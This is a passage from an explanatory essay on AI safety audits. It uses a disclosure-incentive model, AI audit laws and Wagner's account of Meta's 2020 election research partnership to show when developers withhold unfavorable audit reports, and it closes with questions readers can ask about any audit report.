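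Their version of the model includes an equation for the cut-off below which a company stays silent. To apply it to audits, suppose that an audit gives each model a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and that publishing costs nothing. A share *q* of developers has no audit. Readers judge silent developers by their average score, so an audited developer publishes only if its own score is at least that high. The cut-off *t* then satisfies:

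> *q*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *q*) × *t*² / 200

If half of the developers have no audit, *t* is about 41. For example, among 1,000 developers, the 500 without an audit have an average score of 50. Another 207 have audits with scores below 41, averaging about 21, and do not publish them. The average for all 707 is about 41, so none of the 207 would gain by publishing.

If only one developer in ten lacks an audit, the cut-off falls to 24. If every developer has an audit and readers know it, the cut-off falls to zero, and unraveling works as Grossman described.

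A rule that makes the existence of audits public can therefore lead to more published reports, even if it doesn't require publication of the findings. California's SB 53 partly does this for newly released models, and Illinois's SB 315 goes further. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, so readers can know that an audit was due. A fixed schedule for publishing reports also helps, because anyone can notice when one is missing. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report from embedded auditors at least every quarter.

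*Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes a public registry of audit results, partly to avoid secrecy under NDAs and bias from pre-publication reviews. Even a registry that listed only the auditor, the subject and the dates would make it harder for a developer with a bad report to pretend it was never audited.

However, Dranove and Jin cite research showing that compulsory disclosure may lead a company to gather less information, because it would have to publish whatever it finds. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects, and an AI developer might offer its auditor a narrower scope. A disclosure rule works better if it also sets a minimum for what the auditor must examine.

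Readers also have to be suspicious enough of what goes unpublished. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not skeptical enough about the withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Readers of AI audits get very little feedback, since they rarely learn what was in an unpublished report.

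### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election research

A large study hosted by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a useful test of this reasoning from outside AI safety, because an independent observer recorded how Meta behaved. In 2020 Meta and a group of outside academics began to study how the two platforms affected people during the US presidential election. Some users left the platforms for a while, and others saw their feeds in chronological order or stopped seeing posts that friends had reshared. The first four papers came out in July 2023, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs.

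Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. He describes the terms in an interview, Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023):

- Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it.
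- The academics had the final say over the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the papers.
- They registered their plans in advance, and Meta staff outside the research team were not supposed to see results until shortly before publication.
- Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test.
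- Meta kept the raw data. The academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

Wagner concluded that the team's work was rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. But he argued that the project should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

Both parts of his verdict fit the distinction between controlling what is in the papers and controlling what goes unseen. Meta couldn't rewrite the papers, so readers have good reason to trust the results in them. But it had considerable influence over which questions the academics could study and which answers the public saw first.

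The order in which the papers were finished affects what readers can infer from them, whatever the motive for it. Meta's researchers expected the experiments on the platforms to be the least likely to show large effects, and recommended finishing them first. The academics agreed, and three of the first four papers reported such experiments. Wagner points out an innocent explanation, that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the project's 17 planned papers would show a large effect. If the team had picked three papers at random to finish first, there would be a 32% chance that none of them showed one, so three small effects would be some evidence about the remaining papers. If someone picked the three because they looked likely to show small effects, their results would be much weaker evidence about the other 14.

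Meta's Nick Clegg said the four papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal, adding that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause and that a fall in polarization is probably hardest to find during an election campaign.

Wagner also describes a dispute over network data, which shows who follows whom. One team asked for this data on individual users, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have the data, and a Meta researcher replied that the team could have used network data after all. Meta turned out to be providing a different kind for another paper. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood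 each other. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. An AI auditor can run into the same problem.

The academics defended the project by saying it showed the huge value of opening such data to researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), although some of those involved also warned against basing future collaborations on permission. Andrew Guess, lead author on two of the *Science* papers, told Princeton that the academic team had helped decide what data to collect, which questions to ask and how to design the experiments. Wagner agreed that the academics could not have written these papers without Meta. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) went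 further and said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". That is hard to reconcile with Meta's control of the raw data and its right to refuse requests.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper, gives some support to the view that Meta's preferred order didn't hide much. It describes an experiment that removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election and found no detectable effect on polarization, political knowledge or turnout. One paper can't settle the matter, but more evidence of this kind would.

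The defence shows that hosted research can be accurate and worthwhile, and Wagner doesn't dispute this. He objects that the academics' freedom depended on Meta's continued goodwill, which a reader can't verify from the papers. Without Wagner, outsiders might never have heard about the disputed data or the reasons for the order. A contract for a large AI audit could provide for a similar observer, whom neither side chooses alone, with access to the correspondence between auditor and developer.

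### Questions to ask about any audit report

A reader can usually answer some of these questions from the report and the developer's announcement. When neither answers a question, it is safer not to assume the favorable answer. For instance, most published articles on drug trials didn't mention the sponsor's power over publication.

1. Could the developer block the report or change its wording?
2. Would anyone outside have known about the audit if it had gone badly? An announcement made before the auditor had any findings is good evidence that they would.
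3. Could the auditor have found the flaw that worries the reader, given its access and time?
4. What did the auditor ask for and not get?
5. What did the developer remove, and did the cuts affect the conclusions? This matters most for white-box findings, which outsiders can't check for themselves.
6. If the auditor changed its draft after the developer's review, did the developer fix the model or only object to the text?
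7. Who chose and paid the auditor, and does it need another invitation?
8. Does the developer's summary claim more than the auditor's own report supports?
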